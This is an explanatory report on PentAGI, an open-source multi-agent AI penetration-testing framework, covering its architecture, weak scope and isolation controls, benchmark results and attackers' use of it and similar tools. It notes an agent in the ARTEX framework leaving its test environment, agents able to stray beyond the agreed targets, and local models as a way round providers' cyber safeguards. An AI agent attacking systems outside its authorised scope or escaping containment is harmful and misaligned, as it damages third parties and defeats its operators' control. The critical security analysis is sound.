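# PentAGI: VXControl's open-source system of AI agents for penetration testing

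## What is PentAGI, and how widely has it been adopted?

PentAGI is an open-source program in which several AI agents plan and carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. Its developer, VXControl, published it in January 2025 on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, where anyone can download it. The user supplies a target, a goal and access to a language model. Few people noticed PentAGI in its first year, but it became popular within a few weeks in early 2026. By November, security researchers were finding hundreds of copies running on the public internet.

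### Penetration tests

Before a penetration test, the owner of a system hires testers and signs an agreement that sets the scope: which addresses and applications they may attack, on which dates, and what they must leave alone. A bank might allow attacks on its online portal but not on the payment system behind it. The testers need this permission because they do largely what an intruder would do, and the same commands without permission are a crime in most countries. Penetration testing tools are therefore dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack.

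*PentestAgent* (2024), a research paper on automating penetration testing, divides the work into stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which testers find out which of the target's machines respond and what software and versions they run. Next they look for possible entry points, such as a program with a known flaw that nobody has patched. Then they try to exploit what they have found to confirm that the weaknesses are real. One success often leads to another, as when a password from the first server also opens a second. Finally, they write a report on what they got into and how.

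The paper's argument for automation is mostly about cost. Manual testing takes experienced specialists, often in large teams, and most organisations cannot afford them.

### Agents, frameworks and containers

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model requests an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then requests the next action. Each request is a tool call. During a penetration test, the model might request a run of nmap, a program that lists the services a machine offers to the network. If the output shows an old web server, the model might next request a search for known flaws in that version. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the software stops it at a preset limit.

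PentAGI is an agent framework, which is software that gives a language model a role and instructions, connects it to tools, stores the results of earlier steps and sets limits. It contains no language model of its own. The operator connects it either to a model provided over the internet by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, running on local hardware. The quality of a test therefore depends heavily on the model, which VXControl does not make.

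PentAGI runs its security tools inside containers, packaged environments that isolate programs from the rest of the host machine. This limits the damage that commands chosen by an agent can do to the operator's machine, but it doesn't protect the target, which the tools must reach over the network.

### Scanners, copilots and PentAGI

Part of this work was automated long before language models. A vulnerability scanner runs a fixed list of checks, compares the responses with known flaws and lists probable weaknesses. It does not normally test whether an intruder could use one weakness to reach the next, and a person has to remove the false alarms. In PentAGI, a model reads the output of each program and uses it to choose the next step.

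Most of the programs PentAGI runs are familiar. The README (the front page of the code repository) for VXControl's *PentAGI* lists more than 20 professional tools, including nmap, the exploit collection Metasploit, and sqlmap, which tests how a website handles database queries. Human testers have used all three for years. PentAGI adds the coordination that a tester used to supply. *PentAGI*, an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, describes the system as an attempt to automate the entire workflow with minimal human direction.

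Language models were used in penetration testing before PentAGI, but in a more limited role. In PentestGPT, a research prototype from 2023, the model tracked the test and suggested the next step, while a person typed in the command and pasted the output back. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) classifies PentestGPT as a human-in-the-loop copilot, distinct from single-agent systems such as AutoPT and multi-agent systems such as VulnBot. Under this scheme, PentAGI would be a multi-agent system because it divides the work among agents with different roles.

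PentestGPT's human operator was slow but saw every command before it ran and could decline any outside the agreed scope. A PentAGI operator can watch the test through a web interface and pause it, but the test continues if nobody is watching.

"Copilot" best describes PentestGPT in its original form, because the distinction between copilots and autonomous systems has since become less clear. *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for machines at risk, lists PentestGPT among 15 autonomous frameworks.

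### VXControl, the licence and the releases

The project's own documents contain little information about VXControl. The README lists contact addresses at two web domains and links to Discord and Telegram groups, and the copyright notice names only a "PentAGI Development Team". VXControl also offers cloud services (threat intelligence, AI support and premium features), which require a separate licence key. The free program may therefore serve partly to attract users to a commercial product, though VXControl does not describe it that way.

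Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists PentAGI's repository as created on 6 January 2025. The name is short for "Penetration testing Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. PentAGI does one kind, using a model made by others, so the name is better read as a pun or an ambition than as a description. VXControl addresses the program to "information security professionals, researchers, and enthusiasts". Unlike most professionals, enthusiasts may have no client or contract, though many practise lawfully on their own machines.

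VXControl released the code under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. The licence also disclaims any warranty. The licence section of the README does not add a requirement that users act lawfully or have permission to attack the target. Operators are therefore responsible for complying with whatever computer-crime law applies. Separate terms of service apply to the cloud services. A stricter licence for the code would have done little to deter criminals, but it would have let VXControl say that they had breached its terms.

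The repository had two tagged versions by March 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/vxcontrol/pentagi* lists six by February 2026, the newest being 1.1.0, released about a month earlier. Version 2.0 was out by late April. VXControl's release notes, *PentAGI 2.0*, announce direct support for four Chinese model families (DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen) and a dashboard for usage statistics. Operators can also now switch model providers in the middle of a flow, PentAGI's name for one whole job.

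The README from the same month describes an optional setup in which one agent reviews another's progress. VXControl recommends it for smaller models, which people are most likely to run on their own machines. PentAGI itself needs only two processor cores, 4 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of disk space, so a cheap rented server is enough when the model runs elsewhere.

### Stars, forks and maintainers

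Most claims about PentAGI's popularity rest on GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks that any user can add with one click. A fork is a copy of the repository under another account, and it survives if the original disappears. Several sites, including Ecosyste.ms, SourcePulse (*pentagi by vxcontrol*) and HotRepo (*pentagi*), copy the star and fork counts from GitHub and so preserve them at particular dates. *PentAGI Review* (Niels, 2026), a post on a company blog, gives a count for March 2026.

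| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2025 | 105 | 19 | Ecosyste.ms |
| About 20 February 2026 | 749 | 127 | Ecosyste.ms |
| Late March 2026 | Over 12,500 | – | Niels |
| Late May 2026 | 17,239 | – | SourcePulse |
| 2 June 2026 | 17,333 | 2,377 | HotRepo |

PentAGI gained fewer than 650 GitHub stars in the eleven months to February 2026, and then more than 11,700 in about five weeks. Growth accelerated around 22 February, when, according to AIToolly's *PentAGI* (2026), the project was on GitHub's trending list, which features repositories attracting unusual attention. AIToolly, a news aggregator, wrongly gave that day as the project's publication date, which was more than a year earlier. The list shows a project to many more people, some of whom add stars, so the surge was probably in part the result of earlier stars attracting new ones.

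Growth had slowed by late spring. Four Signals' *[GitHub Trending] vxcontrol/pentagi* (2026) lists PentAGI as trending again on 12 September but gives no star count. The 2 June figure is therefore the latest with a firm date, and the present total is probably higher.

GitHub stars measure attention, since a user can star a repository without ever running the code. Thousands of people who read about PentAGI in February may never have opened it again, and few people remove a star after losing interest, so the total mostly goes up. Forks take slightly more intent, and PentAGI had about one for every seven stars, but many people fork a repository just to keep a copy. Neither number counts installations, because VXControl distributes an installer from its own website, so a security team could use PentAGI every week without leaving a trace on GitHub.

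In May 2026, beam's *vxcontrol/pentagi*, a profile on a site that tracks AI tools, listed five contributors to PentAGI, which then had about 17,000 stars. The code had last changed 29 days earlier, which is not unusual after a major release. Five people is a small group for a program that connects more than 20 security tools to about ten model providers and several databases, and everyone who runs PentAGI relies on them to fix PentAGI's own security flaws. As of March 2025, the repository also had no security policy, the file that normally explains how to report such flaws, according to Ecosyste.ms.

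### Running copies on the internet

Internet scans come closer to measuring use. Operators control PentAGI through a web interface, and researchers can find interfaces that are reachable from the public internet and count them as exposed instances. Several groups began publishing such counts in November 2026, after reports that attackers were using ARTEX, a newer framework of the same type, in real intrusions.

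Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, searched an index of internet-facing machines for pages with PentAGI's title. It found more than 700 reachable instances, according to its paper *ARTEX and beyond*, published on 13 November 2026. The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs its own daily scans, counted over 400 on 17 November, and the number dropped below 200 within a week.

The two groups used different data and looked on different days, which probably explains some of the difference between 700 and 400. The later fall may have happened because operators closed their consoles once security firms began writing about them. But the Shadowserver Foundation had only recently started these scans, so a change in what they detected is also possible. The foundation offers no explanation for the drop. PentAGI made up only a little over a tenth of the roughly 3,850 exposed frameworks of all kinds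 on 17 November, and less than a twentieth of about 4,200 by 23 November. ARTEX accounted for around 70% on most days.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a count by the security company Intezer that covered a much longer period, from 1 June to 24 November 2026, and identified each framework by its browser-tab icon. ARTEX came first by a wide margin with 8,427 consoles, so PentAGI had far fewer.

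Several things distort the comparison. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server is counted twice, and many of the consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, which organisations employ to simulate attacks. PentAGI was also online before June, and its total is too low because it leaves out any copy that went offline before then. A six-month total is also not comparable with the Talos figure, which is for a single moment, because the total includes consoles that have since gone offline. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for only eight days.

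No reliable figure exists for the number of organisations that use PentAGI. Counts of exposed instances are a poor substitute, because one company may run several copies and a student may put one online for a weekend. Scans probably miss VXControl's stated intended users most often, since a careful professional team would keep a console full of its client's weaknesses behind a firewall. An exposed console also does not prove bad intent, as the Shadowserver Foundation cautions that security teams use some of these frameworks to find and fix weaknesses in systems they protect.

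## How does PentAGI plan and run a test?

A PentAGI test begins with a message in ordinary language that gives the target, the goal and any limits. The agents then complete the job on their own in automation mode, or with step-by-step direction from the operator in assistant mode. A model writes a new plan for each test because PentAGI has no ready-made attack plans, according to the August 2026 version of VXControl's README. The same request may lead to different plans.

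### From flow to action

PentAGI divides a flow, or whole job, into tasks, subtasks and actions. A PentAGI documentation site hosted on Mintlify, with no named author, defines a task as a major phase of the test, such as reconnaissance. A subtask is a piece of work for one agent, such as identifying the software on a web server. An action is a single step, such as a scan, a search or a file read. PentAGI saves the result of each action, so an operator who doubts a finding can look for the output behind it.

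The generator agent writes the list of subtasks. According to the page on autonomous testing in the same PentAGI documentation, the generator can first search the web, look up past results and take a preliminary look at the target. Once results come in, another agent, the refiner, can add, rewrite, remove or reorder the remaining subtasks. For instance, if a scan finds an unexpected database server, the refiner can add a subtask to examine it.

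Human testers also change their plans as they learn what a target runs. But the refiner can keep changing the list without asking anyone, so an operator who reads only the first version has not reviewed everything PentAGI will do.

### The agents

The main diagram in PentAGI's README shows an orchestrator with three specialists: a researcher that gathers information about the target, a developer that plans the attack and an executor that carries it out. The README's list of agent settings has more than a dozen roles, but none is called researcher, developer or executor, so the diagram is better read as a sketch of the stages of a test. Roughly, the searcher does the researcher's work, the pentester does the executor's, and the generator, refiner and coder share the developer's.

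| Agent | Main job | Default limit on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Primary agent | Coordinates the work and delegates it | 100 |
| Assistant | Works interactively with the operator | 100 |
| Pentester | Runs security tools against the target | 100 |
| Coder | Writes scripts and other code | 100 |
| Installer | Installs and configures tools in the container | 100 |
| Searcher | Researches software and known flaws | 20 |
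| Memorist | Retrieves stored results | 20 |
| Enricher | Gathers background for other agents | 20 |
| Generator | Writes the list of subtasks | 20 |
| Refiner | Revises the list as results arrive | Not stated |
| Adviser | Reviews progress and suggests other approaches; also acts as planner | 20 |
| Reflector | Corrects agents that fail to make a tool call | 20 |
| Reporter | Writes up the results | 20 |

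One language model can fill all of these roles, or an operator can assign a stronger model to one role and a cheaper model to another.

Agents delegate through tool calls. The primary agent sends the pentester a written request and receives its answer as the result of the call. According to the PentAGI documentation, the primary agent can only delegate, seek advice, ask the user a question or finish, and it has no terminal of its own. The pentester has a terminal, file access and a browser, and can call on the coder, installer, searcher, memorist and adviser.

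This division keeps each conversation short and focused, but one agent may leave out something the next one needs.

### Memory and summaries

A language model retains nothing between calls, and a penetration test can produce far more text than fits in one call. PentAGI therefore stores results outside the model and shortens the text it sends back.

The storage is a PostgreSQL database. A separate model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This lets an agent search by meaning, so a query about "weak login pages" could find an earlier note on "poor password checks", although the two share no words. Agents also save guides, answers and code that worked, for use in later tests. An operator who switches to a different vector model has to convert the whole store again, because vectors from different models are not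 comparable.

Operators can add a knowledge graph, a database that records how things relate, such as which tool found which weakness on which server, and when. It is off by default.

Reuse could mix clients' data if a consultancy tests several clients on one installation. A code sample in the documentation for PentAGI's agents limits a memory search to the current flow, which would keep one client's results out of another's test. But saved guides and code are meant to be reused, and an agent might include a client's details in them. Deleting a flow removes its memory entries, but VXControl notes that the flow's files stay on disk until the operator clears them.

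PentAGI also summarises long conversations. By default, a single exchange (a model's message and the tool results that follow) can take up about 16 KB, or somewhat under 3,000 English words, and the latest section of the conversation can take up about 50 KB. Above these sizes, a model condenses the older material, and the software keeps the original if the summary is no shorter.

When output from a terminal or web page exceeds 16 KB, a model summarises it separately in at most 8 KB, with instructions to keep errors, file paths, web addresses and commands. Without these summaries, a long test would soon exceed the model's context limit. But a summary can leave out details that look unimportant at first and may matter later in the test.

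### Call limits and supervision

An agent that gets stuck can repeat a useless step indefinitely, and the model provider charges for every attempt. To prevent this, PentAGI always limits how many tool calls an agent can make. The default limit is 100 for agents that do open-ended work and 20 for those with narrower jobs. As an agent nears its limit, the reflector tells it to finish with what it has.

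The README doesn't give a call limit for the whole flow or specify whether an agent's count restarts with each new job. If the count restarts, ten jobs for the pentester could take 1,000 calls, not including those made by other agents.

The reflector is also used when a model fails three times to produce a tool call, usually because it has described what it would do instead of calling a tool. The reflector analyses the failure and directs the agent to a suitable tool, or to one that ends the job or asks the user a question.

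Two further forms of supervision, execution monitoring and planning, are off by default. Execution monitoring brings in the adviser after five identical tool calls or ten calls in total. The adviser judges whether the agent is getting closer to its goal, and the software attaches the adviser's comments to the next tool result. The planner, which is the adviser in another mode, writes three to seven steps for a specialist before the specialist starts work.

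VXControl considers both essential for models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and reports that they double the quality of results with one such model. They also make a test take two to three times as long and use two to three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for.

All of this supervision concerns an agent's progress. The README credits the planner with "scope management", which means keeping an agent on its current subtask, not within the authorised scope of the test. An agent that makes quick, varied progress against the wrong server would not trigger any of these mechanisms.

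### Hosted and local models

The provider of a hosted model receives much of what the agents find, which may include a client's passwords and unpatched weaknesses, so a tester may need the client's consent. Providers also limit requests. A new Amazon account may allow as few as two a minute to Anthropic's Claude models, too few for several agents to work at a reasonable speed.

VXControl warns that OpenAI's GPT-5 models run unstably with PentAGI and may trigger OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards unless the user has verified access. Individuals get this access by proving their identity to OpenAI. The requirement is a nuisance for legitimate testers, but it is one of the few points at which anyone outside the project checks who is using PentAGI.

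Running an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware avoids the provider's limits and checks, but requires powerful hardware. VXControl's recommended local set-up runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on four high-end graphics cards, and VXControl rates it for at least 12 simultaneous flows. The model must also handle long inputs. VXControl configures local models for 110,000 tokens, although typical work uses about 64,000.

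PentAGI can still send data to outside services when its main model runs locally. By default, it uses OpenAI to turn text into vectors, and the standard set-up of the knowledge graph needs an OpenAI key. An operator who has promised a client that all data will stay in-house must replace the vector service and leave the graph off. The searcher's queries to public search engines could also reveal what software the client runs.

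### Containers and "complete isolation"

Each flow gets its own main container, which PentAGI creates at the start and destroys at the end. For security work, the container normally runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with testing tools. The documentation page on security tools describes limits on processor use, memory and network privileges, and a 20-minute cap on ordinary commands. PentAGI logs every command and its output.

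PentAGI's sandbox relies on containers, which share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Virtual machines have their own kernels, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. A serious flaw in the host's kernel could therefore let a program in the container reach the host, so VXControl's claim in the README that all operations take place in a sandbox "with complete isolation" is too strong.

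The main PentAGI service is a bigger weakness. It creates and destroys containers, so it needs control of Docker, the software that runs them. In the standard set-up, the service runs as root, the account with full power over a Linux system, and controls Docker through Docker's socket, a channel for sending commands to Docker. Docker's advice about coding agents warns that mounting this socket in an agent's container "would give the agent full access to your environment". PentAGI gives the socket to its main service, so an intruder who took over that service would get this power, but a rogue command in the tool container would not automatically get it. Operators can instead connect the service to Docker over the network, so that it no longer has to run as root.

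By default, the web interface accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Cisco Talos and the Shadowserver Foundation counted hundreds of exposed instances, so the operators must have opened them to the internet, either on purpose or through careless configuration.

For production use, VXControl strongly recommends running the tool containers on a second machine, the worker, while the main machine keeps the web interface and databases. According to PentAGI's documentation on distributed set-up, this keeps untrusted code and network problems away from the main system, which suggests that isolation on a single machine is incomplete. The worker also has to accept incoming connections from the networks under test, because some techniques rely on the target connecting back.

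Even a separate worker does not restrict the agent to the agreed target, because a network connection that reaches one server can often reach neighboring servers.

### Scope and human approval

VXControl advises users to put "any scope limitations or rules of engagement" in the first message. These become part of the model's instructions, which a capable model will usually follow. But VXControl doesn't describe a list of permitted addresses that the software checks before it runs a command. The limits could also be left out when one agent writes a request for another, or when a model summarises a long conversation.

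The other safeguards in the documentation are mostly instructions to users. VXControl tells users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to assess, and the August README refers to acceptable-use terms in a separate file. The security tools page lists checking the target's scope as a best practice for users.

According to the documentation of PentAGI's agent system, certain tools act as "barrier functions" that need human approval for destructive operations, potentially illegal actions and anything that affects production systems. The README does not support this. The barrier tools it lists are "done", which ends an agent's work, and "ask", which puts a question to the user. Asking is optional, and its timing is left to the model. It is also hard to see how software could recognise an illegal action without the contract, which it may never have received. It is safer for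 operators to assume that PentAGI has no approval step until someone confirms one in the code.

An operator who is watching can still step in by hand to stop the current task, send new instructions or edit the remaining subtasks.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists "technical containment and hard-coded safety" among its guardrails for AI agents in penetration testing. A PentAGI operator can add some containment from outside with a firewall that lets the tool container reach only the agreed addresses. This limit holds even if the model misreads its instructions. The precaution is worthwhile because an agent running in ARTEX has already left its test environment.

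### An example on a lab server

Suppose a technician owns a small lab with an old server and a router, and wants to find the server's known weaknesses. She sends PentAGI a message in which she gives the server's address, asks for a report and rules out every other machine. She leaves the settings at their defaults, so the adviser's monitoring and the planner are off.

The generator finds nothing relevant in memory and writes three subtasks: identify the server's software, research known flaws in it, and confirm the likely ones. The primary agent uses one of its 100 calls to give the pentester the first subtask. The pentester runs a detailed scan from the container, and the scan produces 40 KB of text.

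That output is well over 16 KB, so a model condenses it before the pentester continues. The pentester receives at most 8 KB, a fifth of the original. The summary lists ten programs and their versions but omits an odd line about an eleventh. PentAGI still has that line, because it logs the terminal output and stores it in the database in pieces. The memorist could retrieve it, but only if something prompts another agent to request it. Six summaries of this size would take up 48 KB and almost fill the conversation's latest section, after which PentAGI would start condensing the earlier summaries again.

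The searcher then looks up the ten programs, which would take all 20 of its calls at two lookups each. As the searcher nears that limit, the reflector tells it to finish, so it returns results for only eight. If the refiner detects the gap, it adds a subtask for the other two. Otherwise, the report will cover only eight programs, and the technician may not realise that any are missing.

In the third subtask, the pentester tries to confirm a flaw, fails, and makes the same request again. The reflector does not intervene, because each request is a valid tool call. If the model doesn't try something else, it can keep repeating the request until it nears 100 calls. With monitoring on, the adviser would suggest a different approach after the fifth identical call.

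Meanwhile, the router's address has turned up in the server's settings. The technician's first message included an instruction not to scan the router, but nothing in the container prevents the pentester from doing so. In her own lab a mistake would waste an evening at most, but in a client's network the next address might belong to another company. She has also set a firewall rule that blocks the container from reaching anything except the server, so an attempt to scan the router would fail. Finally, the reporter writes up the confirmed flaws. The technician downloads the report as a PDF and checks it against the terminal log, where she finds the eleventh program.

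## How well does PentAGI work?

Most outside evidence on PentAGI's performance comes from two tests published in spring 2026, both by companies that sell competing products. In the larger test, PentAGI with a strong model found a little over 40% of the known flaws in an average run, and about 30% of the flaws it reported were not real. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, found about as many of the known flaws with the same model and was faster and cheaper.

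### VXControl's own figure

VXControl's main performance figure for PentAGI comes from tests with a small model, Qwen3.5-27B-FP8. It reports that using monitoring and planning to supervise the model doubles quality but takes two to three times as much time and as many tokens.

VXControl defines quality as "completeness, accuracy, and attack coverage", but it gives no test set, scoring method or number of runs for the figure. A doubling could mean four flaws instead of two, or forty instead of twenty. If VXControl compared only one run with another, the difference could be luck, because the same agent can produce very different results on the same target. A fairer comparison would set a supervised run against the combined findings of the two or three ordinary runs an operator could pay for with the same money.

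The small model may also have performed poorly without supervision. Wavestone, a consultancy, tried several models in Strix, another open-source framework, and concluded in *Agentic AI for Offensive Security* that even 300-billion-parameter models were too weak to run autonomous tests efficiently. VXControl's figure is a reason to try supervision with a small model, but it is little evidence of how well PentAGI works.

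### Ethiack's test on 108 known flaws

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested PentAGI 2.0.0 on three deliberately vulnerable web applications. Most of the team works for Ethiack, a security company whose researchers had listed 108 flaws in the applications, 60 of them in one called vuln-bank.

The researchers compared PentAGI with Strix and Claude Code. They ran PentAGI and Strix with four different models each, and Claude Code only with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each system a web address and told it to find and exploit every flaw. Each set-up ran three times on each target, from a clean installation with default settings, so PentAGI's monitoring and planning were presumably off.

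Many earlier tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score, but the scores leave out any other flaws the agent finds and its false positives (reported flaws that do not exist). Conde and colleagues instead scored the agent's findings. A language model compared each finding with the list of flaws, and an algorithm then matched findings to flaws so that each flaw counted only once. When the team checked this method against 50 findings that experts had already judged, the method got about one wrong.

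The two main measures are recall, the share of known flaws that the agent found, and precision, the share of its findings that were real. F1 combines them as twice their product divided by their sum, so a low value for either lowers F1.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% |
| PentAGI with Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 43% |
| PentAGI with GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% |
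| Strix with Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% |

The paper's text gives Claude Code's exact precision and the differences in precision between the set-ups, so the other precision figures are calculated by subtraction. The recall figures are estimates that fit the published differences in recall and F1.

With Sonnet, PentAGI therefore found about 47 of the 108 flaws in an average run and reported roughly 20 that did not exist. Someone has to check every finding to learn which are real. PentAGI had the highest severity score of any system, with more dangerous flaws earning more points, so its findings were not mostly trivial. But it also produced the most false positives, and its scans were long and expensive. Claude Code was the cheapest and fastest set-up. None of the differences in detection between Claude Code and PentAGI with Sonnet was statistically significant, though three runs are too few to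 rule out a real gap.

Combining the findings of three runs made PentAGI's false positives a bigger problem. With Sonnet, its precision fell sharply, and on one target its F1 was below the average for a single run. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* gives a likely reason. On that target, 75% of the real flaws PentAGI found turned up in all three runs, so repeating the test added few new ones while the false positives accumulated. Strix's runs overlapped much less, and combining them nearly doubled its recall with Sonnet over all three targets, while its precision stayed fairly high. VXControl reports a gain of similar size from supervision, and three runs cost about as much as a supervised one.

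PentAGI's score may be slightly too high or too low because two language-model agents had to convert its report into a list of findings, while Strix and Claude Code produced lists themselves. A finding that matched nothing on the researchers' list of flaws counted as false even if the flaw was real, although the researchers updated the list as they found omissions. All three applications are public, so the models may have seen descriptions of the flaws in training. The test did not measure whether the agents stayed within scope or avoided damage.

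Ethiack also has a commercial interest in the result. The paper leaves out the company's own agent, Hackian, but Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* reports that Hackian beat PentAGI with Sonnet by almost 17 points on F1. The company acknowledges that readers should distrust such a claim, and has published the scoring code and the list of flaws so others can repeat the test.

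### Escape's test on a mock shop

Escape's *Benchmarking AI Pentesting Tools* compares five tools on Duck Store, a mock online shop with 20 known flaws. In April 2026, Escape gave each tool the shop's interface documentation and two sets of login details. Escape counted a flaw only if the tool exploited it or gave clear proof of it.

| Tool | Model | Flaws found (of 20) | False positives | Duration |
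|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Several | 15 | 6% | 4 hours |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 7% | 10 minutes |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 | 10% | 4 hours |
| Shannon | DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 | 25% | 6 hours |
| Strix | DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 | 0% | 2 hours |

PentAGI did well on injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into, for example, a database query, and on flaws that let one user open another's records. It found no cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in other visitors' browsers, and none of the access-control flaws. Its false-positive rate was about one false finding for every nine real ones. That is much better than its result with Sonnet in Ethiack's test, but the two tests used different models, and Escape's rate covered only findings of high or medium severity.

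Escape ran each tool once, so Strix may have found only one flaw through bad luck. Claude Code also had a stronger model than PentAGI, which makes their comparison uneven. Escape sells the winning product and chose the target, but it had no obvious reason to favour PentAGI over the other two open-source frameworks, so its result for PentAGI is still useful as a rough check.

### Comparable systems on networks

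Both of these tests used web applications. A full penetration test often involves a network, where an attacker uses one machine to reach the next. Several research teams have tested other systems on such attacks, but those systems' scores do not apply to PentAGI.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did not include PentAGI among the systems they reviewed in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, but they tested other systems on 120 vulnerable containers. They picked the containers at random from Vulhub, a public collection, and removed identifying labels so that the models could not recognise them. They scored each attempt on eleven milestones, from listing the services on a machine to gaining administrator control and moving to other machines. This gave partial credit to an agent that found a way in but couldn't use it, and showed where each attempt stopped.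 Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5 and no special additions, outperformed all the earlier systems they tested.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* also left out PentAGI. None of the five systems it tested took over more than two of the five machines in the hardest target, a simulated company network called GOAD. The researchers examined 200 failed attempts across all their targets. In 58% of them, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but planned badly or lost track of what it had learned. For example, it might find a password early on and no longer have it when it reached the login page.

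ARTEMIS, a research system from late 2025, was tested against ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. It found nine real flaws and outperformed nine of the professionals, according to Intelliway's *AI pentesting, what the research says about offensive agents* (2026). It also reported some false positives, so a person still had to check its work. This kind of system can therefore compete with professionals, but PentAGI has a different design and has not been put through the same test.

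Wavestone got a less impressive result when it tried Strix on one of its own business applications. The test took about an hour and cost around $5. Strix missed an exposed administration page with a default password, which Wavestone says no human tester would overlook, and reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

### How much comes from the model?

In a rough comparison using Ethiack's data, the choice of framework and the choice of model both had large effects. When both frameworks used Sonnet, PentAGI's recall was 17 points higher than Strix's and its precision was 26 points lower. Within PentAGI, replacing GPT-5.4 with Sonnet raised recall by 14 points and lowered precision by 12. PentAGI also had higher recall and lower precision than Strix when both used GPT-5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus, so the framework is probably part of the reason it reports more flaws, both real and false.

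Better models tend to shrink the differences between frameworks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, the five systems solved between 27% and 39% of 104 web challenges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With the newer GPT-5, they solved between 40% and 49%, so the weakest system with the new model beat the strongest with the old one. The researchers argue that many frameworks make up for weaknesses that later models no longer have. PentAGI uses summaries, which help a model that can read only a short text, and separate roles, which help one that struggles with long instructions.

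In *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues tested 13 open-source frameworks and found that extra features often didn't help. One framework's score rose from 42 to 57 when they removed its knowledge base, because mismatched information had sent the agent in the wrong direction. Another did about as well with a reduced set of tools as with the full set. Claude Code and Kimi CLI, two general coding agents given simple prompts, beat most of the specialised frameworks. PentAGI's memory and long list of tools may still be useful, but confirming this would require testing PentAGI with and without them.

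Newer models have also been released since the two tests of PentAGI. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* compares some of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over three runs each on the company's benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did best overall. All the models ran inside Hackian, so their scores do not transfer to PentAGI.

Even so, the spring scores for PentAGI are probably out of date. An operator can connect PentAGI to a newer model, and PentAGI would probably find more flaws with it than with Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek v3.2. The size of the improvement is hard to predict, because VXControl warns that GPT-5 models run unstably in PentAGI, and Peng and colleagues found that frameworks need adjusting to the model they use.

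Even a very strong model needs software to carry out its commands, but a basic agent loop can do that. The best evidence that a more elaborate framework helps concerns long attacks. In Wang and colleagues' CheckMate system, a conventional planning program tracks what the agent has achieved and which actions are now possible. CheckMate improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20% and cut time and cost by more than half. PentestGPT v2, a redesign of the earlier copilot, estimates how hard each line of attack is likely to be and drops unpromising ones. It took over four of GOAD's five machines.

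PentAGI also keeps and revises a plan, but a language model writes the plan and decides when to change it. Whether this helps a strong model is unclear. The closest evidence is Ethiack's comparison of PentAGI with Claude Code, in which PentAGI's extra structure did not clearly improve detection with Sonnet 4.6. That test involved single web applications, where long plans matter less than on a company network.

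These scores do not measure the practical value of PentAGI's command logs and support for local models. A consultancy might accept a slower test to get a complete record of what the agent did. It would still need a person to check the findings and look for flaws that PentAGI missed.

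## Has PentAGI been misused, and should such tools be openly released?

Attackers have probably used PentAGI in real intrusions, but there is little public evidence of this, because warnings mention it only in lists of similar tools. Investigators have described the misuse of three other open-source frameworks, ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, in much more detail. The owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew their code in autumn 2026, but copies are still available. PentAGI had more than 2,000 forks by June, so withdrawing it now would probably do little to stop criminals.

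### Reports that name PentAGI

The most prominent warning about such frameworks was *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and published on 30 October. It followed intrusions in which attackers had used agent frameworks to automate much of the work. On 16 November, the group published a broader update on the misuse of AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

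Reed (2026) reports in *Google Threat Intelligence Group Finds Multiple Cyber Attacks Using Pentesting AI* that Google and Mandiant found attackers had moved from writing prompts by hand to using autonomous frameworks such as ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Reed's short news-site summary does not link PentAGI to any particular victim or group. Reed also notes that Google and Mandiant do not say how many intrusions involved these frameworks.

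Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned in late November about automated attacks with tools including ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and PentAGI, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The article covers both warnings in one sentence, so PentAGI may appear in only one of them.

The hundreds of exposed PentAGI instances are not evidence of attacks, since defenders run such tools too.

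The lack of detailed cases is also weak evidence that PentAGI has not been misused. The Hacker News explains that ARTEX, PentAGI and similar frameworks run on the attacker's own server and leave no copy of themselves on the victim's machine. Victims see the activity of the security tools that the frameworks run, many of which human attackers also use. Investigators may therefore know that an attack was automated without knowing which framework was used.

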